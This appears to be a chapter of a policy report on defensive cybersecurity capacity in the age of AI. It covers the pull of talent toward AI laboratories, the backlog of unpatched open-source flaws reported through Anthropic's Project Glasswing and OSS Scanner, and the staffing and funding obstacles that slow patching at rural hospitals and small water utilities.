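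The existing data give only hints about how many people belong among the 20. In an older survey of 254 recent doctoral graduates from leading US AI programmes, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 80 per cent planned careers in US academia or industry, so at most a fifth were aiming for government, non-profits or jobs abroad. International students earned about half the computer science doctorates in the Computing Research Association's survey. US federal agencies generally hire only citizens, so many of these graduates couldn't have joined CISA whatever it paid.

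Some people who leave universities never had the option of staying. Revelio Labs (2025), a workforce-data company, attributes the move to outside research jobs partly to a shortage of tenure-track posts. Such a shortage can exist even while some posts stay empty, because departments may be competing for the same few candidates. Revelio Labs (2026) later found that academia and research were among the most common backgrounds of people moving into AI engineering and project coordination, but those jobs are spread across the whole economy.

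General-model laboratories can also draw researchers away from defensive tools without hiring them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites studies finding that AI research is concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially when companies take part. Money is one likely reason, since researchers who need a company's computers have good reason to choose problems the company cares about. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent the same amount on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

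None of these datasets tracks people who move from patching projects or grid-monitoring teams to laboratories, so the claim that laboratories are emptying those teams rests on anecdotes.

### Defensive work inside laboratories

Some people may produce more protection at a laboratory than they would have elsewhere. Anthropic has advertised for product engineers to build security tools and work directly with customers, and a successful product could reach more organisations than a university prototype. Another Anthropic advert, with the same salary range, lists hardening the company's own software pipeline and networks among the useful skills. That work mainly protects Anthropic, although everyone benefits if it prevents the theft of a dangerous model. The adverts are evidence of the company's plans, but not of how much protection it delivers or whether a small utility could afford the product.

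Former laboratory employees could also use their skills and money to found defensive companies. Anthropic shareholders, including current and former staff, sold about $4.66 billion of shares in April 2026, and some of that money could pay for start-ups. But equity can also keep staff at a laboratory, because most of Anthropic's restricted stock units require four years of service. The evidence that laboratory staff move to defensive start-ups is anecdotal. Researchers could learn more by following the later careers of teams from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, but they would need to ask whether the founders could have started the same companies without first working at a laboratory.

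A more recent reply is that defensive teams need fewer people because AI now does part of the work. Citing Anthropic's share prospectus, Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A small defensive team with similar tools might do work that once took a large one. However, these are the company's own figures in a document meant for investors, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more protection. Anthropic's workforce also grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If AI makes engineers more productive everywhere, laboratories may want even more of them.

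### Ways to keep people in defensive work

Fellowships can raise the pay of people who do defensive work, but they can't match everything a laboratory offers. Raising 20 assistant professors from about $175,000 a year to $320,000 would cost about $2.9 million a year. Matching OpenAI's average stock-based pay for the same 20 would cost another $30 million. Fellowships are therefore most likely to help people who already want to do public work and would accept a good salary without shares. Funding more permanent posts would make more sense for people who leave because they can't find one.

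Special pay scales, which let an agency exceed its normal salaries, have the same limit. Secondments partly avoid this limit because the laboratory keeps paying the engineer who goes to work for an agency or a non-profit organisation. They create a conflict of interest if the agency also buys from the laboratory or tests its models. Compute grants, which give researchers time on large computers, help those who would leave a university for better equipment rather than better pay.

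There is little evidence about whether any of these remedies strengthens defence. The US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme, has recruited nearly 500 private-sector engineers to secure government systems, according to IBTimes UK. This suggests the government can attract people from companies, but we can't tell from the headcount whether the systems became safer or what the engineers would have done otherwise. CISA has waived its usual hiring limits, but about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearance in September, a delay that higher pay wouldn't shorten.

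The case for fellowships, secondments, special pay scales and compute grants still rests on reasoning and anecdotes. If a fellowship had more good applicants than places, its funder could get better evidence by choosing at random among equally strong candidates. Five years later, the funder could compare what share of the candidates accepted and turned away in that draw were building defensive tools.

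## Why do fixes lag behind findings in open-source software?

Most open-source maintainers don't work for a laboratory or an agency, and many aren't paid at all. A flaw in their code usually remains until one of them releases a fix. In 2026, AI models began finding flaws much faster than maintainers could deal with them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its strongest model to find and repair flaws, and the project has left a detailed public record of the problem.

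### What Project Glasswing did

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April with 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects. It gave these partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. One of the model's early finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

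Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model, and donated $4 million. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, two security programmes within the Linux Foundation, received $2.5 million, and the Apache Software Foundation, which supports another large group of projects, received $1.5 million. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic values the credits at its own prices and partners can use them for repairs as well as searches, but credits can't pay volunteers for their time. The programme later grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

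Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that its models find counts as a candidate. Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. It sends others straight to the maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything at once.

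The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first large set of results. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the company's running count of reports and patches from the same day. The latest version of the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives figures for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
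| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Known patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. Before the November update, Anthropic discovered that many of its reports duplicated one another. It stopped counting the duplicates, along with some findings it had withdrawn (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

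In May, the model rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 per cent were real flaws, but that only 62 per cent were high or critical. More than a quarter of the candidates they checked were therefore real flaws that the model had rated too severely.

### How much has been fixed?

The 6 per cent figure from May made maintainers look slower than they were. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, early in the usual 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers also release fixes without saying that they concern security, so Anthropic has to search for these fixes using Claude and thinks it misses some.

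Maintainers also seem to have started with the worst flaws. By Anthropic's estimate, 530 of the reports it had sent by May concerned high- or critical-severity flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of those, or 14 per cent. They had patched 22 of the other 1,066, or 2 per cent. Leaving minor flaws until later is sensible for a project short of time.

By November, the 90-day window no longer explained the shortfall, since every report from the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those 1,596 reports, they would cover only 39 per cent of them. The remainder includes silent fixes, duplicates and reports that maintainers rejected, so not all of it represents unpatched vulnerabilities, but it is too large to be explained by recent reports alone.

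Outsiders have had trouble checking these numbers. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts entries in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings in coded form until the company can publish the details. In September, VulnCheck (2026) found 202 entries marked as fixed. By November the count had risen only to 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), although Anthropic had added 4,613 entries in between. Garrity counts 5,083 reported findings and the dashboard shows 5,087, so the two sources probably cover the same reports but differ in when they record a fix. Anthropic may wait to mark a fix in the ledger until it can identify the flaw publicly. Either way, most of the reports have no known patch.

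Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the May figures odd and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without seeing details. He also disputed the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The ledger partly addresses the trust complaint. Each entry is a digital fingerprint of a finding, so when Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't changed them. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is real.

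Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster than open-source projects. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 in three weeks using a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to who does the work. A company can assign its own engineers to fix its code, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers and a private exchange with whoever found the flaw. These are Anthropic's figures, and the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, but they make it hard to blame the delay on the difficulty of writing patches.

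### How a backlog grows

A project's backlog at the end of a week is last week's backlog, plus the reports that arrived, minus the reports that maintainers closed:

new backlog = old backlog + arrivals − closures

From May to November, Anthropic's count of reports rose by about 149 a week and its count of patches by about 23. The number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The true backlog is smaller because maintainers also close reports by rejecting them. Faster discovery can't reduce that backlog.

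For example, if a small project has two volunteers with ten hours a week between them for security, and each report takes four hours, they can close 2.5 reports a week. They can keep up with two new reports a week, but if five arrive each week, the backlog grows by 130 reports in a year. To keep up, they would have to double their hours or halve the time each report takes.

A single large batch of reports can do as much harm as a higher weekly rate. With two reports arriving each week, our volunteers can close one extra report every two weeks, so a batch of 45 would take them 90 weeks to clear.

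Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now receive hundreds at a time. One cause is OpenClaw, a free AI agent that almost anyone can set up to search projects for bugs and report them automatically. Many people who send reports can't answer a maintainer's questions about them.

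Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites a count of 88,601 new CVE records between January and 29 October 2026, more than double the number at the same point in 2025. Anthropic's Glasswing programme had produced only 230 of them by early November, or about a quarter of one per cent. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) also reports record use of the channel through which researchers privately report vulnerabilities to projects.

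Scanning code for vulnerabilities has become very quick. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes full scans of 230 code repositories in three days in August, using a later Mythos model. Another good scanner would therefore mainly add to the number of incoming reports. If too few defensive tools are being built for open-source software, the shortage is more likely to be in the tools and people that help close reports than in scanners.

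How much harm the backlog has done is less clear. A flaw that only Anthropic and a maintainer know about is no more dangerous than it was before the scan. In June, VulnCheck raised the worry that other people with AI tools, including attackers, would find many of the same flaws independently. In November, however, Garrity noted that attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws credited to Glasswing. This is mildly reassuring about the past seven months, but attackers don't announce every flaw they use, and models with similar capabilities are spreading.

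### What one report costs a maintainer

When a maintainer of the image library receives a report about the caption flaw, she has to read it, open the attached image to see whether the program crashes, and search for earlier reports of the same problem. She then has to decide whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in normal use. If so, she writes and tests a fix, works out which past versions contain the flaw, drafts a public advisory and prepares a release.

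Fixes lag partly because maintainers need time to understand each security report. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing project, says this used to take 30 minutes to an hour per report before any repair could begin, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. At that rate, understanding a batch of 45 reports would take 22.5 to 45 hours.

A maintainer can skip the later steps for a duplicate report, but only after she has recognised it as a duplicate. One scanner might report a crash where the library copies the caption, while another reports a crash much later, when the program uses the memory that the caption overwrote. These look like separate flaws until someone traces both to the missing check. Private reporting makes duplicates more common because people can't see what others have already sent. Anthropic had trouble with duplicates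 even among its own findings. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates among the ledger's 7,349 entries, and maintainers had already received many of them.

Valid reports take longest because they go through every step. In October, the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a huge number of products, brought a release forward by a few weeks after a report of one significant flaw. The release was also due to fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities, as curl's lead developer explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

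Three weeks later, on 5 November, curl's maintainers received a much larger batch of findings in an automated email disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. They had signed up for OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that scans projects on request and leaves the maintainers to sort the results. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he turned the 45 vulnerabilities into separate public reports, spreading the work over several days to soften the impact on the team, and that the maintainers reached an initial verdict on each.

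They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security consequence, and three weren't bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Many of the reports came with a proposed patch, and a few patches were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. When Stenberg published his account, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

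So 41 of the scanner's 45 reports, or 91 per cent, identified a real problem in the code, but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. He also notes that curl has recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. This affects how to interpret Glasswing's totals, because 3,225 of the reports on Anthropic's dashboard reached maintainers without an outside check. If those reports resemble curl's, most of them describe ordinary bugs, and the low patching rate is much less alarming.

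Fixes do not necessarily lag behind findings. People have searched curl's code for decades, and in May *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that an earlier Mythos scan had found just one vulnerability. Less well-maintained projects probably have more serious flaws left to find and fewer people to fix them.

### Reducing the number of reports

Many projects and companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting real vulnerabilities. When writing a report took days, few people would do it on the off chance of a payment. AI lets somebody send dozens of plausible reports with almost no effort and hope that one pays. curl ended its rewards in early 2026 for this reason. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, hoped that careless reporters would lose interest and that the best ones would keep reporting without payment.

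At the same time, curl left HackerOne, the platform that had handled its reports, and asked people to use GitHub or email. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), those channels worked less well than expected, and curl returned to HackerOne after a month, still without rewards. The 22 vulnerabilities in the October release suggest that people kept sending real reports. But ending a bounty does not reduce reports from people who weren't seeking money, including a laboratory testing its own model.

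Some projects require bug reports to include a reproducer, a file or script that triggers the fault. This filters out reports that the sender never checked. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, a personal blog post, recommends this practice. It also describes how the Linux kernel maintainers made their reporting channel public so that people could check for duplicates before submitting. curl now also publishes more of its reports early, partly so that outsiders can help assess and fix them.

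Public reporting suits minor bugs better than flaws that let somebody take over a machine, because attackers can read the reports too. Reproducers screen out only the weakest reports. Anthropic included reproducers with its reports to curl, and the maintainers still had 41 problems to fix.

The OpenJS Foundation supports many JavaScript projects. Its team for assigning CVE numbers suspended security work from 17 September to 6 October, following a similar break by curl, and watched only for emergencies. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that there were none. The team still published 34 CVEs that September, a monthly record, all in the 16 days before the break. Gascón says that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript projects, and he wanted to show them that resting is acceptable. The break may help keep those volunteers, but it didn't reduce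 their work much, since reports arrived at only slightly below the usual rate while nobody was processing them.

### Sending fixes along with findings

GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and its parent company Microsoft tried to do more of the work of checking findings and preparing fixes before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a specific fix. The manual checks took them about two days per project on average.

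By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56 per cent), 商傳媒 reports. The rate for Anthropic's reports was 12 per cent, but the comparison favours the pilot, which covered only six well-known projects. All six had received support from a GitHub security fund, and they averaged fewer than 17 reports each. Only 14 of the fixes had appeared in an official release, so users still had no official release that fixed the other 85 flaws.

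The security company Trail of Bits has also been sending patches. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported in June that more than 30 projects had joined the company's programme. Maintainers had accepted 37 of the 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) that its engineers submitted, or 58 per cent. They had closed 19 of the engineers' 51 public issues with a fix, or 37 per cent. Some of the accepted changes added tests or features that maintainers had wanted anyway, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the value of attaching a patch. GitHub could measure it by attaching checked fixes to a random half of its next reports and recording how many hours maintainers spent on each report.

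Both programmes move work from maintainers to paid specialists, who are also scarce. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report, and its six outside firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of its candidates by November. OSS Scanner avoids this limit by passing the sorting back to maintainers. Garrity objects that this shifts the burden onto the people Glasswing promised to help. But curl asked to take part, and Stenberg thinks somebody else would have found and reported the same problems if Anthropic hadn't. He is now considering withdrawing if future findings are equally trivial.

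### Paying for maintainers' time

Three weeks before Glasswing began, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers handle the reports AI tools produce. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" wouldn't solve the problem. He put more emphasis on people to help overworked maintainers sort and process the reports.

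Most of the money would have to pay for people's time. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, $12.5 million pays for about 60 of them for one year, while Alpha-Omega hopes to reach hundreds of thousands of projects. The engineers would have to focus on the projects that the most other software depends on, or build tools that save every maintainer some work. Tools that recognise duplicates and test proposed patches would shorten the steps that now take up maintainers' evenings, and would be a better use of a grant than another scanner.

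Hired help is less useful to projects whose maintainers don't respond. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports. Some of the maintainers who didn't respond may be busy, and a few may have fixed the flaw without replying, but some projects have no active maintainer. Those projects need a maintainer of last resort, a paid team that can take over and release a fix. Open-source licences generally let anyone publish a repaired copy without permission, but distributing it is harder. Products that contain the original code won't receive the repair unless the team gains control of the original project or each manufacturer switches to the copy.

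## Why do hospitals and utilities struggle to use tools that already exist?

After a maintainer releases a fix and a manufacturer adds it to a product, somebody still has to install it on the machines people depend on. Hospitals and water companies can take months to do this, even when they know about the fix and it is free. The same obstacles slow their use of narrow defensive AI tools, so a good product may be on sale for years without protecting them.

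### Old equipment and small staffs

Scanners and pumps tend to last longer than the software that controls them. A hospital may expect fifteen years of use from a scanner whose operating system stops getting security updates after ten. The scanner still takes good pictures, so replacing it early means spending a lot of money on a problem that no doctor or patient has noticed. If the hospital keeps it, any new vulnerability in the operating system will probably remain unpatched until the scanner wears out.

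Other machines have up-to-date software, but staff can't easily stop them. Most updates need a restart, and a restart can go wrong. Intensive care wards and water plants run all night, so they have no idle hours for restarts as an office does. A large software company would first test the update on a copy of the system, but a small utility has no spare treatment plant, so it has to test on the equipment that supplies the town.

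Many organisations also don't know exactly what they own. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how this hurt Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. In March 2017 Equifax learned of a serious flaw in free web software it used and patched it within days, but missed one application in an old part of its systems. Its process relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Attackers got in through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Auditors had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching tools years earlier. Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, which is far more than most small hospitals have.

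A small water company has fewer systems to track, but also far fewer people. Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, says it typically has one to three technical staff, who cover several jobs and rely heavily on contractors (MeriTalk, 2026). *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports a 2024 survey in which 71 per cent of water facilities had limited or no monitoring of their control networks. In the same survey, 39 per cent couldn't run by hand during an attack or weren't sure whether they could. Those facilities also have no manual fallback they can count on if an update fails.

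### Installing one patch

Suppose the manufacturers of the hospital scan viewer and the pumping station display have both heard about the caption flaw. According to Murphy and Stone, each owner then has to find out whether it has the affected version and uses the faulty feature. Next, it has to choose between the fix and a temporary workaround, test the fix with its other systems, and install it without disrupting its work too much.

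At the hospital, a technician looks for every viewer that contains the image library, though product manuals may not mention it. If the manufacturer hasn't released an update, she probably can't change the viewer herself, partly because of certification rules for medical devices. While she waits, she might block it from opening images from outside the hospital. When the update arrives, she checks that the viewer still opens old scans and files new ones under the right patient. She also has to schedule the installation with the radiologists and give them another way to read urgent scans while the viewer is off. If the update fails, she has to restore the old version, which is still vulnerable.

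At a water plant, the person responsible for updating a display to fix a flaw may also test the water and repair the pumps. The contractor who installed the display may be the only person who knows how to update it. Before switching it off, the operator fills the storage tanks and sends a colleague to the station to run the pumps by hand. Afterwards, the operator compares the readings on the screen with the gauges on the pipes, because a wrong tank level could cause more trouble than the flaw. If the utility has six stations with the same display, this work has to be repeated at each one.

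Waiting for the manufacturer can take longer than any of this work. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a free encryption library that let attackers steal sensitive information from servers. The fix was simple, and many users of the affected web servers and browsers upgraded quickly. But owners of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. Products whose manufacturers had gone out of business never received an update.

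An AI tool could shorten the search. Murphy and Stone expect AI to build inventories by reading system logs and network traffic, and to match them with new CVE records. AI could also show the technician that her viewer never uses the faulty feature, so she could skip the job. They expect less benefit from using AI to write patches faster, because many attacks succeed long after a patch exists. They cite a claim by Project Zero, Google's flaw-finding team, that 96.9 per cent of the previously unknown flaws it found had a patch before its disclosure deadline. Murphy and Stone wrote before AI-generated reports swamped open-source maintainers, so writing patches may be a bigger constraint now.

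How much time the inventory saves depends on the rest of the process. If a water company takes 10 days to discover that its display has the flaw, 60 to get the update and 30 more to wait for a safe day to install it, an instant search cuts the total from 100 days to 90. The tool helps much more if nobody would otherwise have found the display, as happened with Equifax's forgotten application.

AI can also add work and expense. Every hospital and plant has its own mix of equipment, so someone has to connect the tool to it, and running a model continuously costs money. If a monitoring tool raises ten false alarms a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, a technician spends more than three hours a day on them. A small utility may therefore do better with a service whose own staff check the alarms, even if its software is no better.

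### When attacks become cheap

Murphy and Stone argue that slow-moving organisations are about to lose a form of protection they never paid for. They call these "trailing-edge organizations", meaning ones that depend on old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. Many have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. In a simplified version of the argument, a criminal attacks when

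p × G > c

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what the criminal gains if it does, and c is its cost, including the risk of arrest.

If a clinic would pay a $40,000 ransom and an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, the attack is worth $4,000 on average. A criminal whose time costs $5,000 will leave the clinic alone. If an AI agent can do the same work for $200, the attack becomes profitable although the clinic's defences haven't changed. To make it unprofitable again, the clinic would have to cut the chance of success below half a per cent.

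Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attacks easier, by letting untrained people carry them out, and less risky, by making attackers harder to trace. It may also make attacks more likely to succeed, because attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit before slow organisations install the patch. One of the two researchers exploited several serious vulnerabilities within hours using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model several generations old by 2026, working only from the CVE descriptions and the software's change history.

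The 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked computers around the world and demanded ransoms, shows why the time taken to install a patch matters. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before the attack, and about a month before a working demonstration of the exploit became public. Anyone who installed it in that first month was safe. If attackers need only hours to write an exploit, a hospital that still takes a month to install patches is less safe than before.

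The argument assumes that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited attacks so far. The evidence for this is indirect, namely that there seem to be many more vulnerable organisations than attacks. But attackers may instead be avoiding some targets so as not to provoke governments. Murphy and Stone reply that this restraint will be harder to maintain with more attackers, and that attackers can't predict how much damage they will do anyway. Their reply is a good reason to worry about future attacks, but it doesn't show which explanation is right about past ones.

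Criminals also need victims to pay. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. Even if break-ins become cheaper, attacking a small clinic won't be profitable if the clinic can't pay or if collecting the ransom still takes human work.

This objection is much weaker for water companies, whose attackers may not want money. At least 12 states were responding to suspected Iranian attacks in August 2026, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). A government that wants to frighten people doesn't need a ransom, and AI could let it attack many more small utilities than its staff could by hand. So the conclusion seems to hold for water, although the reasoning about profit doesn't.

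The argument also assumes that slow organisations won't benefit much from defensive AI. Murphy and Stone accept that these organisations will benefit indirectly when large suppliers use AI to fix their own products, and that in the long run new code should have fewer flaws per line. An online payroll service can pass on these improvements without its customers doing anything, but a pumping station display can't, so the argument applies best to equipment that organisations have to maintain themselves. These organisations could spend more on security once attacks increase, as companies tend to do after a breach, but many would then be competing for the same few specialists.

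### Money and people

Some organisations spend little on security because they don't expect an attack, but many rural hospitals don't have the money. About half of those in the US operate at a loss, and more than 700, or about a third, are at risk of closing, according to a hospital group's presentation described in Carolina Journal's *Legislators question NCDHHS, hospitals on rural health*. The group was warning legislators about cuts, so it had reason to stress the danger. But even if these figures are only roughly right, they undermine the models of security spending, which assume that an organisation can afford any tool that saves more than it costs. A hospital that is struggling to pay its nurses may have to turn down such a tool.

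Many high-end security tools cost at least six figures, according to experts quoted in Montana Public Radio's *Tech giants to offer free cybersecurity services to small and rural hospitals* (2024), and rural hospitals also have trouble recruiting people to run them. Google and Microsoft offered small hospitals a year of free security assessments and large discounts on their tools. Security experts welcomed the offer but warned that the hospitals could struggle to pay again without later support.

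Congress has since created a $50 billion fund for rural health, to be spent over five years. Rural hospitals expect to lose $137 billion over the next decade, according to an estimate from KFF, a health research organisation, cited in AP's *Concerns over a Nebraska hospital show how a $50B rural health fund* (2026). CBS News' *Big companies position themselves for payday from $50B federal rural health fund* reports that states can use no more than 15 per cent of their awards to pay hospitals and clinics for patient care. Those payments could cover at most $7.5 billion of the expected losses, or about 5 per cent. States also plan to pay companies to strengthen cybersecurity, so a hospital could receive a new security product from the fund while cutting the staff who would use it.

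Water utilities struggle because so many of them are small. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, and 91 per cent of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to the University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative's *Hunting Viruses in Your Water System* (2026). If each of these roughly 45,500 small systems hired a cybersecurity specialist for $100,000 a year, they would spend $4.6 billion in total and probably couldn't find enough people. If 20 utilities shared each specialist, each utility would pay $5,000 a year, and they would need about 2,300 specialists. This is why many people in the industry favour shared services. AWWA (2026), the main US association of water professionals, wants Congress to add cybersecurity to the Circuit Rider Program, which sends technical advisers to rural water systems.

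Utilities may be more confident than their equipment justifies. In AWWA's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* (2025), only a quarter of small systems reported limited ability to put security controls in place. Yet 71 per cent of respondents in the survey Parsons describes had little or no monitoring, though the two surveys asked different questions of different samples.

Patching is slow outside the US too. In the UK, 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year, according to government figures cited by Murphy and Stone. These figures cover businesses in general rather than hospitals or waterworks. The National Health Service, which WannaCry severely disrupted in 2017, is a closer comparison with US hospitals.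 British hospitals have a national funder, which rural American hospitals lack, but that evidently wasn't enough to get the patch installed on every machine in the two months before the attack.

### Are free tools enough?

The Cyber Readiness Institute, which trains small organisations in basic security, ran a Microsoft-sponsored trial of a free course for US water utilities. Each utility chose a "Cyber Leader" to study passwords, software updates, phishing and safe file storage, and to write a plan for responding to attacks. The institute also offered free coaches, who met the leaders regularly. To finish, a utility had to submit its plan and policies for review and confirm that it had trained its staff.

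The institute hoped to reach up to 200 utilities in two years. According to Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, 113 expressed interest, 72 began and 43 finished. Twelve of the 72 chose not to have a coach. The study's best-known result is the published completion rates, 76.7 per cent for utilities with a coach and 23.3 per cent for those without. Cybersecurity Dive reported these rates, and *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) cites the study as showing that coached utilities were three times as likely to finish. Cyber Readiness Institute's *Beyond the Tap* describes the completion rate with a coach as "over 300% higher", although 76.7 is only 229 per cent higher than 23.3.

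The two rates don't fit the study's own totals. If 12 utilities had no coach, 60 had one, and 76.7 per cent of 60 is 46, which is more than the 43 that finished altogether. The percentages add up to 100 and match 33 and 10 as shares of the 43 finishers. If they were calculated that way, 33 of the 60 coached utilities finished (55 per cent), compared with 10 of the 12 without a coach (83 per cent), which is the opposite of the published claim.

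The institute may also have misreported the size of the groups, so the threefold figure needs a corrected count before anyone relies on it. Even the reversed result wouldn't show that coaches do harm, because utilities chose whether to have one. Confident utilities may have been both more likely to refuse a coach and more likely to finish.

It also isn't entirely clear what counts as finishing the course. In the first phase, 35 of 59 utilities completed it, but only five had earned the certificate that required the institute to check their work, according to Cyber Readiness Institute's *Building Cyber Resilience*. Many participants stopped 84 per cent of the way through because a lesson titled "Congratulations" came too early, and the institute moved that lesson to the end.

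The study is better evidence that being free isn't enough. Staff telephoned more than 1,100 utilities, and only a handful began the course. Over half of the utilities recruited through water associations finished it, compared with a third of the others, perhaps because they trusted the associations or because association members were already better organised. Asked what might stop them from acting on the training, respondents most often chose a lack of security staff (26 responses) or money (24). The utilities that dropped out gave no reasons, so the usual explanation, that they were too busy, comes from those that finished. Completion rates were similar for small and large utilities, which is a little surprising if small staffs are the main obstacle.

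More than 90 per cent of the 57 people who answered the feedback survey felt that they understood security basics better, and a similar share expected to act on the training. These responses don't show whether the utilities went on to install updates sooner or keep out more attackers.

Cleaveland may still be right that free software and AI credits won't help a small utility much without people to put them to use. The work of installing one patch supports that view better than the coaching figures do. But a coach who explains a policy doesn't update the display, and the utility may need someone to come and do it.

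### Programmes that send help

Three US programmes launched in 2026 go further than training.

| | Water Watch Center | Project Watershed 250 | Project Lifeline 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 7 August | 31 August | 26 October |
| Place | 26 states by November | Texas | South Carolina |
| For | Water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people | Water and wastewater utilities | Rural hospitals |
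| Who pays | The centre, with philanthropic money | Free to utilities; companies provide services | Free to hospitals; companies and public bodies take part |
| Help | Monitoring, advice, response to attacks | Assessments, test attacks, repairs, AI tools | Network defences, backup technology, finding high-risk devices |
| Sites reached | More than 100 had made contact | No figure at launch | No figure at launch |

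The Water Watch Center grew out of DEF CON Franklin, a University of Chicago project that recruits volunteers from the DEF CON hacker conference. Over two years, the project signed up nearly 450 volunteers and paired many of them with utilities in seven states. Even if each volunteer had helped a different utility, they would have reached only 1 per cent of the country's small systems. The project and the National Rural Water Association therefore began paying security companies, starting with five. Defendify (2026), one of the five, promises round-the-clock monitoring and response, so a utility's only technician would no longer have to handle most of the alarms.

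Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, provided the centre's seed money. *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) reports that DEF CON Franklin is looking for more grants, but that its founder thinks the federal government will eventually have to step in. Monitoring costs money every month, so a single grant can start the service but can't keep it running.

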